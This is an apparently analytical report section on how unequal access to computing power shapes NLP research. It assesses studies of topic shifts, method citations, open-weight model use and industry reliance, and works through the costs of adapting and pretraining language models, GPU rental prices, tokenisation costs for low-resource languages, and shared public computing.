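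Surveys give more direct evidence that a shortage of computing power changes what people study. One respondent to CSET's survey deliberately picked projects that the shortage would not block. The change can also be useful. Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often responded to tight resources by developing ideas that others later scale up.

### Richer teams and rising topics

To compare the topics of richer and poorer groups, one has to classify the groups themselves. Liang and Yu, in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, a workshop paper from December 2025, tried this with papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, published between 2010 and September 2022. They measured whether a topic was gaining or losing popularity with a topic shift ratio:

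topic shift ratio = topic's share of papers in a given year / topic's share of papers in all earlier years

Suppose language models are the topic of 6% of papers in 2020 and 3% of earlier papers. Each 2020 paper on language models then gets a score of 2, the ratio of the two shares. If parsing falls from 8% to 4%, each 2020 parsing paper gets 0.5.

The topics that rose most after 2016 were language models, text generation, question answering, work combining text with images, and computational social science. Those that declined most were machine translation, speech, syntax, grammar correction, and resources and evaluation. Papers from richer teams had higher ratios than those from poorer ones. The difference was statistically significant, but Liang and Yu do not report its size, and in a collection this large even a tiny difference would be significant.

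A rising topic is not necessarily an expensive one. Much computational social science needs little hardware, while machine translation was among the field's heaviest users of computing for years. Richer teams were also already over-represented in the rising topics in 2016, a year before the transformer, so the cost of large language models can't be how the difference began. (A figure caption describes the period as "after 2016", which would weaken this point.)

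The measure of wealth is a bigger problem because it contains no information about hardware. Liang and Yu used a 2023 survey of American universities' spending on computer and information science research to train a model that predicts this spending from 15 publication statistics. They then applied the model to every institution in their data, including companies and foreign universities. They classed the top 10% of institutions as high-resource and gave each team the level of its highest-ranked institution.

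The model explained 91% of the variation in spending among the universities in its training data, but only 41% among universities outside it. Its accuracy for companies and foreign universities is unknown. Citation and publication counts account for 51% of the total weight across the model's 15 statistics, so "high-resource" largely means widely published and cited.

This makes the finding partly circular. If two universities have equal budgets but one studies language models and the other parsing, the first will probably collect more citations as its topic grows. The model would then rate the first as richer, and it would appear in the data as a richer university working on a growing topic.

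### Do poorer teams use richer teams' methods less?

Liang and Yu also examined how poorer teams cite richer ones. They trained a classifier on sentences that people had labelled by purpose, and used it to sort citations of Anthology papers into three types. A background citation mentions earlier work ("Smith also studied this problem"), a method citation uses the cited paper's model, dataset or software ("we fine-tune Smith's model"), and a result citation compares findings. In tests, 81% of the citations the classifier labelled as method citations were correct, and it found 79% of the actual method citations.

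The share of method citations fell over time, and it fell fastest where poorer teams cited richer ones:

| Citations | Share that use a method, at the start of the trend line | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| All citations of Anthology papers | 30.8% | −0.14 points |
| Poorer teams citing richer teams | 33.1% | −0.58 points |
| The same, rising topics only | 29.8% | −0.67 points |
| The same, declining topics only | 34.5% | −0.47 points |

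The share follows a linear trend that falls 0.58 percentage points a year, from about 33% in 2010 to 26% in 2022. Liang and Yu conclude that a lack of resources increasingly keeps poorer teams from adopting richer teams' methods.

The share can fall even when poorer teams use more of the richer teams' methods. Suppose a typical paper from a poorer team cited 15 works by richer teams in 2010 and used methods from five of them, or 33%. If a similar paper in 2022 cited 27 and used methods from seven, the share would be 26%. Something like this is plausible because background citations grew across the whole field.

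The study also doesn't include how often richer teams use one another's methods, which would be the most useful comparison. If that share fell just as fast, cost would be a poor explanation. The share in the table also fell in declining topics, where the newest and largest models should matter less.

Liang and Yu's regressions give their conclusion some support, since method citations were less common when the gap in estimated resources between the citing and cited teams was larger. But the regressions explain only 0.7% to 2.3% of the variation, and the resource estimates are unreliable. There may still be a real effect, though other factors could account for much of the variation.

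A change in where researchers publish their tools could produce the same trend, because Liang and Yu counted only citations of Anthology papers. A poorer team might have used a parser described at ACL in 2012, then switched by 2021 to RoBERTa, which came out as a preprint, or GPT-3, which was published at NeurIPS. The team would then rely more on a rich company's work, but its citations of these models would not be counted. The effect would probably be strongest in the rising topics, which depend most on such models.

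Authors may also stop citing a tool once it becomes standard, or cite it where a classifier cannot tell that they used it. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in their count of AI models used across the sciences. If researchers cite BERT as an important advance in a paper's introduction and later describe fine-tuning it without repeating the citation, the paper seems only to mention BERT.

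The data also end two months before ChatGPT came out and five months before Meta released the first Llama model. The decline, whatever its cause, is therefore weak evidence about whether poorer groups can use richer groups' methods now.

### Models that anyone can download

Llama, the most used model family in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, comes from one of the richest companies in the field. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and it became the most common starting point for researchers outside the company.

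Dong and colleagues used a language model to find the models used in 74,029 Anthology papers from 2018 to June 2026. They searched the full text so they could also catch tools that papers used but never cited. In a check of 100 papers, about 95% of the extracted models were correct. Since 2023, 53.6% of papers have used at least one open-weight large language model. Meta's models appear in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's Qwen models in 8,788.

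Most of these papers use small models. Models with 7 billion parameters appear in 12,198 papers and models with 8 billion in 8,826, compared with 4,605 for models with 70 billion. Just running a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 GB of memory, which requires two of the largest A100s rather than one desktop card. Hardware may therefore affect the size of the models researchers use more than whether they can use one at all.

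Dong and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions. The index is 0 if every institution has an equal share and close to 1 if one institution has nearly all of it. In 2026, open-weight models with up to 10 billion parameters scored about 0.82, and BERT and its contemporaries scored around 0.81. Those values are high partly because some institutions publish far more papers of every kind. Models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90.

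The higher score for large models is consistent with hardware limiting their use, but it is not strong evidence. Fewer papers use the largest models, and anything rare tends to be unevenly spread across institutions because most of them have none.

The models researchers use also vary with national wealth. In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight large language models was ten percentage points higher had about 32% higher GDP per person, while a ten-point higher share using BERT-era models went with 26% lower GDP per person. Researchers in poorer countries may be adopting newer models more slowly because they lack hardware. Yet in all seven European countries among the 20 with the most papers, BERT-era models were still the most used type from 2023 onwards. Researchers in rich countries evidently have other reasons to keep using older models, such as tasks that don't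 need a newer one.

The release of Llama is a better test of whether lack of access had been holding researchers back. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compared the activity of language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after the announcement, relative to a comparison group. Their public contributions rose significantly. The increase came mainly from academics, with no notable change among researchers in industry, as one would expect if academics had been short of good models and companies had not. However, GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after Llama and may have caused some of the increase. Code contributions also measure activity rather than the success of the research.

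### Access or dependence

A university group that builds on Llama can use work it could not have afforded to do itself, but it also depends on companies to keep supplying such models. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined this reliance by reading 100 randomly chosen EMNLP 2022 papers by hand.

Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pretrained model. The rate was 86% both for papers by academics alone (43 of 50) and for papers with a company author (38 of 44), so academics in this sample were no less able to use such models. The two groups did contribute somewhat different things:

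| Contribution | Academic papers (50) | Papers with a company author (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of a new best result | 36 | 33 |
| Analysis of existing models or methods | 11 | 5 |
| New dataset | 10 | 16 |
| New pretrained model | 2 | 5 |

A paper could make more than one kind of contribution. The differences would fit a preference among academics for work that needs less compute, but in a sample this small each could also be due to chance. Academics claimed new best results about as often as companies did. Their average relative improvement was less than half that of companies, but the difference disappeared when Aitken and colleagues compared absolute scores.

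The best-known finding is about the datasets, pretrained models and earlier best results that these papers relied on most. Among those published in 2022, a majority of each type had an author from a company. Only 13.3% of all Anthology papers that year had one, so Aitken and colleagues conclude that reliance on industry was at least three times what one would expect.

That comparison probably exaggerates the reliance. The 13.3% comes from an earlier count by Abdalla and colleagues, which included only large listed technology firms, while the new survey counted any company. By the broader definition, 44% of the survey's papers had a company author, and Bosten and Kleinberg put the share for NLP as a whole at 36% in 2022. A bare majority is not much higher than either figure. The result is much more convincing for pretrained models, nearly all of which came from industry.

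This can be seen as ordinary collaboration, in which companies pay for the expensive step and university groups study, adapt and sometimes outperform the result. A less favourable reading is that academics have little choice. Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so much that one could not succeed without it. A group that refused to use industry's models in 2022 would have had trouble publishing at EMNLP, so companies' decisions about what to release could influence what the whole field studies.

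Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved corporate capture, in which companies steer research towards their own interests. To prove it, they would have to show that researchers would otherwise have asked different questions. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement. This would be informative but difficult, because companies may be drawn to subfields that were already changing.

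Newer evidence shows that researchers' dependence on providers varies with how they get a model. A provider can withdraw a model that it offers only through an API, but it cannot take back parameters that researchers have already downloaded. Dong and colleagues found that, by June 2026, about a third of the papers that used a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one version that its provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, every model used from these three companies had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

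Open-weight models also allow more kinds of research. Trišović and colleagues found that when scientists adopted an open model, they modified it 40% of the time, compared with 18% for closed models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers can check only with open-weight models. A group limited to an API may therefore be unable to answer some questions, however many queries it can afford.

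Scientific papers increasingly use AI models without modifying them. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examines 104,226 papers that cite AI models, about 80% of them in computer science. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of papers that modified or built on a model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, while the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. Among papers from the Global South that used or extended a model, the share relying on one available only through an API rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any region. In China, counted separately, it was 3.0%. Most of the Global South papers still used models that could be downloaded, but their reliance on APIs grew fastest.

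Researchers who download open-weight models still depend on a few companies to release new ones. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, examined 157,446 papers from many fields that used large language models. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one model family, 44% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026. If Alibaba stopped releasing new Qwen models, researchers could keep using the old ones but would need another source of newer ones.

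Researchers' choice of model depends on more than hardware. In 2026, among papers that used a single model family, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions and 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for other differences. Language, familiarity and the services available in each country may all contribute to this gap.

The form in which researchers receive computing power also seems to affect which models they use and whether they build on them. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging donated hardware or time on a shared supercomputer were 1.1 percentage points more likely to modify or build on a model than otherwise similar papers. Papers acknowledging credits from a cloud or API provider were no more likely to do so, and they were 3.8 points less likely to use an open-weight model. These differences are small,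 and researchers who already planned to use a commercial model may have applied for credits for that reason. But one reason to expect such differences is that a lab can run any model that fits on a donated GPU but can spend a provider's credits only on what that provider offers.

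## What it costs to adapt a language model, and who cannot pay

A group that can download a model still has to pay for the computing to adapt it. The last of the four claims is that this cost is rising and keeps people out. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one of the most common sizes in NLP papers, the cost ranges from a few dollars to a few million, depending on how much of the model the group wants to change. Most adaptation is at the cheap end, where a lack of memory, text or a budget line is often a bigger obstacle than the price.

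### Five tasks and their prices

A simple rule gives the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, or word fragment, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Suppose a team wants to teach a 7-billion-parameter model a new language by continuing its pretraining on 10 billion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the job needs 6 × 7 billion × 10 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, and a well-run job might reach 40% of that, or about 125 trillion. One A100 would therefore need about 935 hours (39 days), and eight would need about five days.

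Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 cloud providers. In November 2026 the median for the group of chips that includes the A100 and H100 was $1.60 an hour, which puts the run at about $1,500. The H100 costs more per hour, but the total is similar. In mid-October it rented for $2.74 an hour and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, it trained models about twice as fast as the A100, so the same job would cost roughly $1,200 to $1,550.

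The table applies the same method to the other tasks, with the A100 at $1.60 an hour.

| Task | Text | Memory, before intermediate results | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting through an API | 1 million tokens of answers | None | None | $4–30 |
| Fine-tuning a few added parameters | 30 million tokens | 4–15 GB | 2 | $3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 30 million tokens | 112 GB | 3 | $4.50 |
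| Continued pretraining for a new language | 10 billion tokens | 112 GB | 935 | $1,500 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 300 billion tokens | 112 GB | 28,000 | $45,000 |

Prompting means putting instructions or examples in the text sent to a model, without changing the model. The API prices come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China, cost $4 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Providers also charge for input. The fine-tuning rows assume 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which the model reads three times.

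The training run in the last row is small by current standards. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 1.4 million A100-hours and cost $2.2 million, about 1,500 times as much as teaching an existing model a new language.

Each figure covers one successful run. A team that needed 20 full attempts at continued pretraining would pay $30,000. Teams can usually cut this cost by first testing settings on a small part of the text. They also have to pay people to collect the text and check the results, and for a $3 fine-tuning run this work will cost far more than the GPU.

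### What fits on one card

A low hourly price doesn't help if the model is too big for the GPU. Full fine-tuning in the example needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, unless the team moves some of the data into the computer's main memory, which slows training.

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The model's weights take 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Such coarse values are hard to adjust in small steps, so teams usually keep them fixed and train a small set of new weights alongside them.

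The most common way to do this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA* (2025), a study of translation for Irish, recommends it for researchers who work on small languages with little computing. For a table of parameters W, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product:

adapted W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adding such pairs throughout a 7-billion-parameter model gives roughly 40 million new parameters. Only these need gradients and optimiser averages, which come to about 0.6 GB:

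| Method | Weights | Added for training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14 GB | 98 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 0.6 GB | 14.6 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 3.5 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.1 GB |

Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of each step, which can take more room than the model. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) used a single 24 GB card, an NVIDIA L4 rented through Google's Colab Pro service, to adapt models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Loading models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at 4 bits left about 20 GB free, but the card could still process only one example at a time. The paper put the largest usable model at about 14 billion parameters.

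The same team put the limit for full fine-tuning on this card at 2.7 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the limit would be 1.5 billion, so the higher limit requires a set-up that uses less memory per parameter. The team chose much smaller models for full fine-tuning, with at most 355 million parameters. A researcher with one such card can therefore adapt a fairly capable model with LoRA, but can retrain every parameter only in models that are small by today's standards.

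LoRA saves much less time than memory. Training still runs the text through all the frozen parameters and skips only the calculation of their updates, about a third of the arithmetic. LoRA therefore helps a lab whose GPU has little memory a lot, but does little for a lab that has a large GPU for only a few hours. It also changes the model less than full fine-tuning does, and the smaller change is usually enough for a new task but may not be for a language that was rare in the model's training data.

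### Pretraining on academic hardware

Some research questions, such as whether a different mix of training text gives a better model, require training a model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues tested how much of this training academics could do on one to eight GPUs. They used about 2,000 GPU-hours to time nearly 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and settings.

With default settings, 9 of 20 combinations of Pythia model and multi-GPU machine failed because they ran out of memory. The team then turned on improvements that have no drawback for the user, such as faster versions of standard routines, and searched through methods that save memory but slow training down. One of these discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. With the best settings, all 20 combinations worked, and the 11 that had already worked ran 4.3 times as fast on average.

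The memory-saving methods add work, but they sometimes made training faster because the freed memory let the GPU handle more examples at once. The best combination was hard to guess, and a typical one took 2.3 times as long, so a lab without an experienced engineer could easily waste more than half its computing time. Finding the best settings took only a few hours for each model and machine, and the team released its code so that others could do the same.

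The best settings cut the time needed to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s from 41 days to 18. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days. The paper's title refers to a choice between four H100s, which cost about $130,000 and would finish in 8 days, and two RTX 3090s, which cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days.

The times of 18 days on four A100s and 108 days on two RTX 3090s are probably too short. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule above gives 1.8 × 10²¹ operations for the 1-billion-parameter model. Four A100s would need almost 17 days at their theoretical peak. The default time of 41 days implies that they ran at about 40% of peak, which is normal for a well-run job, while 18 days implies 93%, which real training doesn't reach. Two RTX 3090s would need 149 days at their peak of 70 TFLOP/s each, so 108 days looks impossible.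 The rule is approximate and slightly overestimates the operations for a model this small, but not by enough to explain the difference.

An error in scaling up from a few training steps seems more likely than a GPU exceeding its specification, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn that real runs may have further overhead. Their results are still good evidence about which models fit on which machines, but a lab with four A100s should plan for closer to 41 days than to 18.

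The cost comparison is also useful, though its prices date from 2024. They spread the price of a machine over five years:

cost of a run = price of the machine × days of the run / 1,825

A run that takes nine days on eight A100s costs about $800 if the hardware was bought for $160,000, and a run on four H100s costs about $600. These figures assume that the machine is busy every day for five years, and they leave out electricity and staff. If the machine is idle half the time, the cost per run doubles. For a lab that could keep a machine busy, buying was still much cheaper than renting. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving the same capacity from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

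### Which prices are rising

Reports that AI is becoming more expensive and reports that it is becoming cheaper are usually about different prices.

| What is priced | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 3.5 times as much each year | Since 2020 |
| Running the newest top models on a benchmark | 3 to 18 times as much each year | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| An hour on the newest GPUs | $2.12 to $5.45 | October 2024 to November 2026 |
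| An hour on A100- and H100-era GPUs | $1.35 to $1.60 | Same |
| An hour on older GPUs | $1.77 to $1.06 | Same |
| Reaching a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times less each year | April 2024 to November 2025 |

The training figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 shows that the cost multiplies by about 3.4 each year, close to the published 3.5. Almost nobody who adapts a model pays this cost, but it matters to them indirectly because a company that has spent more on a model may be less willing to give it away.

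The GPU rents come from Sarı's index. The median rent for the newest chips rose steeply partly because the mix of chips in that group changed. The group includes NVIDIA's B200 and B300, which providers could hardly have offered in October 2024, along with a cheaper gaming card and an AMD chip that became available at different times. The median would have risen as the expensive chips arrived even if no single chip's rent had changed. The older groups have a similar problem, since in October 2024 the oldest chips had a higher median rent than the A100 and H100 group, which makes sense only if different providers were renting them out.

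Other evidence confirms that rents rose in 2026. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly prices for four NVIDIA GPUs by 17–21% from 1 October. In November an NVIDIA executive said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to a Chinese report on the company's earnings call (East Money, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). NVIDIA benefits from presenting its old chips as valuable, and "up to" describes the most extreme contract, but the other sources also show rents rising.

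Some buyers could not find GPUs at any price. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s earlier in 2026, and half of them had sold out. A shortage like this mainly hurts groups that want to pretrain. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining take one to eight GPUs, which are easier to find, and if rents doubled, the new-language example would cost $3,000 instead of $1,500.

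Epoch AI expects the pressure on computing capacity to continue. It estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies that combine large and small models, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If the estimates are right, the largest models will become more expensive to use and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect these users to lose access to capabilities they already have, because small models improve so quickly.

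Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given test score fell. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest price any provider charged. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value, and roughly half as fast among all models. The rate also depended heavily on the score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Users of the weakest models had the least to gain, since those models were already very cheap.

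*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in prices per token. The cheapest class of models halved in price every 1.1 years (about 47% a year). The top models showed no steady decline, mainly because many of them now "reason" at length before answering. Du puts the price of models that do this at 31.5 times the price of those that don't.

Total bills can rise while prices fall, because people use more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a finding from October 2026 that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. Epoch AI also cites reports that Apple allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, or about $75,000 over a working year, which a university group can't match. This spending could separate rich labs from poor ones more than the cost of adapting a model does, but it pays for help with the research, not the adaptation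 itself.

The falling prices are imperfect evidence about access because they rely on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. This matters for small languages, since a cheap model that matches last year's best model on English science questions may be much worse in Hausa.

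### Students, small firms and public bodies

A price of $1,500 is low for a research project, but most academics in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget to pay it from, so the job would have to fit on the machines they already have. Four A100s would finish the new-language run in just under ten days, which is about the limit of what a typical respondent could get. Four RTX 3090s have 96 GB of memory in total, and the run needs 112 GB. They could instead train a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 10 billion tokens in about six days at 40% of their peak speed.

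Students had the clearest disadvantage in the 2021 survey by Lee and colleagues. They reported the fewest GPUs, and they failed to reproduce earlier results for lack of computing power significantly more often than researchers at large companies did (p = 0.002). No other difference between job groups on that question passed the survey's strict significance threshold, although the gap between students and heads of academic labs was also sizeable (p = 0.026). The survey came before most of the small open-weight models that students now use, so the gap may have narrowed for adapting models, but probably not for reproducing the newest large models.

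Small firms had little trouble running experiments despite having few GPUs, and reviewers less often asked them for experiments they could not afford. They therefore provide little evidence of exclusion, at least among firms close enough to the research community to answer an ACL survey. A small firm's main expense is likely to be running its model after adapting it. One GPU rented around the clock at $1.60 an hour costs $14,000 a year, more than nine times the cost of the new-language run. Rising GPU rental prices therefore affect a firm that serves customers every day much more than a researcher who trains a model once.

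The case for public bodies is mostly inferred from their circumstances. A hospital or court may have confidential text that it cannot send to an outside company, which rules out most APIs. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on site takes one desktop GPU, and fine-tuning it with LoRA takes little more, so most hospitals should be able to afford the hardware. Finding someone who can set up, secure and test the model may be harder. Surveys of researchers can't settle this, because they don't cover the people who would make the decision.

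NLP researchers fairly often name cost as a limitation of their work. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorts the limitations stated in NLP papers. "High financial cost" occurs 1,026 times, or 6.39% of the total, and covers cloud fees, API charges and paid datasets that make a method too expensive for others to repeat or use. These are researchers' guesses about other people's budgets, so the figure shows that researchers know about the problem, but it doesn't measure how many people can't afford the methods.

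### Languages that take more tokens

Speakers of some languages pay more for the same service. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, using a list of fragments learned mostly from English and other languages with a lot of text online. Common English words usually stay whole, while words in other languages often break into several tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) lists three consequences. The same message costs more, because providers charge by the token. The answer takes longer, because models produce tokens one at a time. Less text fits within the limit on how many tokens a model can process at once.

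The usual measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) found a fertility of 2.8 for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu. These figures can't be turned directly into costs, because a word in one language may express as much as several in another. The Swahili word *nitakupenda* means "I will love you". If a tokeniser splits it into four tokens and keeps each of the four English words whole, Swahili has four times the fertility in this example, but both versions use four tokens and so cost the same. Counting the tokens in translations of the same text gives a fair comparison.

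If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, its API bill doubles. Its training cost roughly doubles too, by the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. *The Token Tax* puts the training cost at four times as much, on the grounds that it grows with the square of the text's length. Only attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage, grows that way, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the computation for a 7-billion-parameter model reading passages of about 2,000 tokens.

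By Du's figures, the cheapest models halve in price every 1.1 years, so a speaker who pays double the English price today will pay today's English price in a little over a year. English will also have become cheaper by then, and the ratio will stay the same until someone builds a better tokeniser. The difference is a few cents for a person who sends a few messages a day, but it could determine whether a school system or a health line with millions of messages can afford the service.

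Having less room for text can make a task impossible as well as more expensive. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) compared ways to adapt models to languages including Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai, under conditions meant to resemble those of a lab with little computing power. The team had to leave out several experiments because the text did not fit in the space available.

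### What groups working on small languages run into

The same team tried to fit a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a new tokeniser that could have split Thai text into fewer tokens. Training the tokeniser needed more than 2 terabytes of ordinary computer memory, twice what the team's cluster allowed. The team rented a machine with 2 terabytes, but training failed there too. Nobody could have predicted this problem from a count of GPUs. Using a smaller sample of text might have solved it, but the episode shows that a team may lack the hardware for the usual remedy for expensive tokens.

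Other groups managed with much less. *Less is More* (2026) adapted a small model to Armenian to judge whether two texts have similar meanings, as a search engine must. Most of the training text was machine-translated English Reddit posts, and producing 10,000 pairs through an API would cost under $20. The team had 16 AMD GPUs on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, but reports that a single V100 or A100 is enough for competitive results. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the 16 GPUs amount to about 6,100 TFLOP/s, which would put such a paper in the top 5% by capacity, even though its main point is that others don't need that much hardware.

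Speech recognition takes more memory. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) fine-tuned three models on recordings in six languages. These are the costs for a baseline of 200 hours of recordings:

| Model | Peak GPU memory | One model for all six languages | A model for one language, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 29.1 GB | 79 hours | 26 hours |
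| Phi-4 | 71.2 GB | 53 hours | 6 hours |
| MMS | 26.6 GB | Not applicable | 15 hours |

None of the three models fits on a 24 GB desktop card in this form, and Phi-4 needs a data-centre GPU. On a machine large enough to hold them, the longest job would cost about $130 per GPU. The cheapest approach depends on the model. Adapting six separate Whisper models, one per language, takes about 156 hours, twice as long as adapting one shared model. Six separate Phi-4 models take about 36 hours, which is less than a shared one takes. A group that needs only one language would pay a fraction of the total.

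Researchers with access to a supercomputer can still run short of computing power. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used Sweden's shared academic machines to study how to adapt models to new languages, but covered only twelve languages and a few small model sizes, citing computing constraints. As in the Thai study, the shortage limited how much the researchers could compare, but they were still able to adapt a model.

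These groups all completed a paper, so they can't show how many others gave up. *SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA* cites a review which found that researchers working on small languages rarely pretrain from scratch and mostly fine-tune or prompt existing models. It suggests that a lack of computing power could be a barrier. A lack of text would explain the same pattern, since pretraining a large model on so little is rarely worthwhile, however many GPUs are available.

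The claim about cost is weaker for languages with little text, because the price of training depends on how much text there is to train on. Adding a language with 10 billion tokens of usable text to a 7-billion-parameter model costs $1,500, while adding one with 100 million tokens costs about $15. Continued pretraining is therefore cheapest for the languages with the least writing online, but the result is likely to be poor because the model has so little to learn from. More GPUs would help a group working on such a language to produce artificial text or try more methods, but would not replace the missing books, recordings and speakers.

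### Smaller models and smaller updates

Among the remedies, small open-weight models have the best record. In the 2021 survey, 75.6% of respondents said their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models along with the large ones. Developers have since released many small models, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters now appear in thousands of NLP papers. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on the science test at low and medium prices. Closed models had the best scores overall, so a group with little money still cannot get the best performance.

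Lee and colleagues also asked how conferences could encourage such releases. Of the respondents, 59.3% supported a visible mark on the paper, and 50.6% wanted reviewers to reward authors who share models. NAACL tried badges in 2022 and awarded 175 for code, 98 for models and 20 for results that others had reproduced. These numbers show that many authors will share a model when asked, but not that the badge persuaded them or that the models were small enough for others to use.

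Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA make those models much easier to adapt. In the example above, LoRA on 4-bit weights cuts the memory from 112 GB to 4 GB plus intermediate results. The Bashkir project shows that the approach works on a card that can be rented by the month. Neither remedy helps with research on pretraining. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 4,000 A100-hours at 40% of peak, or $6,400, and a study that compares ten training recipes would need ten such runs.

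### Shared public computing

Public machines can fill part of that gap. The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computing from government agencies and companies. The pilot has supported roughly 900 teams and educators, but some of them may have had other machines to use, so this count doesn't measure how much the pilot helped. A fair test would compare teams that received computing time with similar teams that applied but did not receive it. The closest evidence is the study of XSEDE, an older American programme, which found that larger allocations led to more papers.

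Adaptation is a good use of public computing because a moderately sized cluster can serve many people. Running continuously, 200 A100s provide about 1.75 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough for some 1,870 runs like the new-language example, or for pretraining a single 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about four-fifths of the year. A programme to widen access has to choose between these uses. Favouring small jobs would reach far more people but do little for academics who want to study how large models are made.

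Shared machines also have limits, such as long queues and the memory limit that the Thai project reached. Someone learning to fine-tune a model needs many short sessions, often in the same afternoon, so a rented desktop GPU may suit them better than a large allocation on a supercomputer.

### Reviewers and the cost of one more experiment

A reviewer's request can cost almost nothing or more than the whole project. Suppose researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and the reviewer asks them to repeat the test on one with 70 billion. The computation increases tenfold, to about $45 of GPU time. But full fine-tuning now needs 1,120 GB of memory, or at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs, which means linking two servers, and many academics cannot do that. With LoRA and 4-bit weights, the larger model takes 35 GB and could fit on one 80 GB GPU. If the reviewer instead asks them to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter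 model in a different way, the cost is about $6,400.

Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers look at the computing budget reported in a paper before they ask for more experiments. This would cost nothing, and it might spare expense for students especially, who have the least to spend. It depends on papers reporting their budgets in a usable form, and many don't. It also protects only people who have already managed to submit a paper.
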